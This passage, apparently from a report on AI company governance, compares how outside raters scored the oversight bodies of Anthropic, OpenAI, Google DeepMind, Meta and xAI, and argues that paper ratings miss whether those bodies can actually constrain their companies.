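Smaller disagreements would be more informative than a public quarrel, because they should happen fairly often in a healthy relationship. For example, the trustees might reject a proposed outside reviewer, send back a Risk Report or elect a director whom Amodei had advised against. It would be much more worrying if none of these ever happened than if there were never a public quarrel.

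### How outside raters score these bodies

Two groups have scored AI companies' governance in some detail. Stelling and colleagues gave risk governance a separate score in their study of safety policies. One researcher made the first assessment, and two others checked the scores for consistency between companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It then asked seven experts to weigh the evidence as they liked and give letter grades, which it averaged. Not every expert graded every subject.

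| Company | Risk governance in its safety policy (Stelling and colleagues) | Governance and accountability (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | B |
| OpenAI | 35% | C |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | C- |
| Meta | 15% | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | F |

Anthropic came first in both assessments. Stelling and colleagues gave it 77% for openness about test results, partly because its May 2025 policy promised to share summaries with the board and the Trust. Anthropic received this credit for informing the trustees, whether or not they had any power to decide.

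An oversight body can score highly without having the power to stop its company. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, the best score for an advisory committee, because the policy described the group's duties clearly. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override the group. Both judgments are reasonable, since the score concerns whether a company has an advisory committee and the recommendation concerns whether anyone must follow its advice.

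Three of the four indicators behind Anthropic's B from the Future of Life Institute concern whistleblowing, so this grade, too, is mostly not about the Trust. Anthropic averaged 5.7 out of 10 for the quality of its whistleblowing policy, compared with 5.6 for Google and 5.4 for OpenAI. It scored zero on having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives or directors, while Google and OpenAI both scored 10. The Trust could provide such a channel, since the executives cannot dismiss the trustees.

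The institute's evidence on the Trust for the fourth indicator, which covers company structure, was out of date. It reused its entry from summer 2025, which relied on Anthropic's own announcements. The entry described five trustees, although only three were serving in June 2026, and treated the Trust's majority on the board as still to come. By then the Trust had gained a majority and lost it when Jay Kreps resigned. An expert who graded Anthropic from that entry would not have known about the two vacancies on the Trust or the one on the board.

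Both groups acknowledge that they cannot observe what happens inside a company. Stelling and colleagues measured whether a policy contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is well designed or whether the company keeps it. They mention that xAI released Grok 4 without the usual report on its tests, despite having promised to share such results. The institute had to assume that companies' official statements were true.

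The planned share sale, Microsoft's ability to hire the whole staff, and the directors' lack of allies inside the company decided the outcome at OpenAI in November 2023. A rating based on legal documents a month earlier would probably have ranked OpenAI's board among the best protected in the industry. The nonprofit could dismiss the chief executive, its directors had no duty to investors, and Microsoft had no vote.

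Raters could collect some of this information without access to confidential meetings. The Future of Life Institute already surveys companies, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered its latest survey, which included sixteen questions about whistleblowing. The institute could also ask how many times in the past year an oversight body had requested information, objected to a decision or changed one, and how much of the staff's wealth depended on the next share sale.
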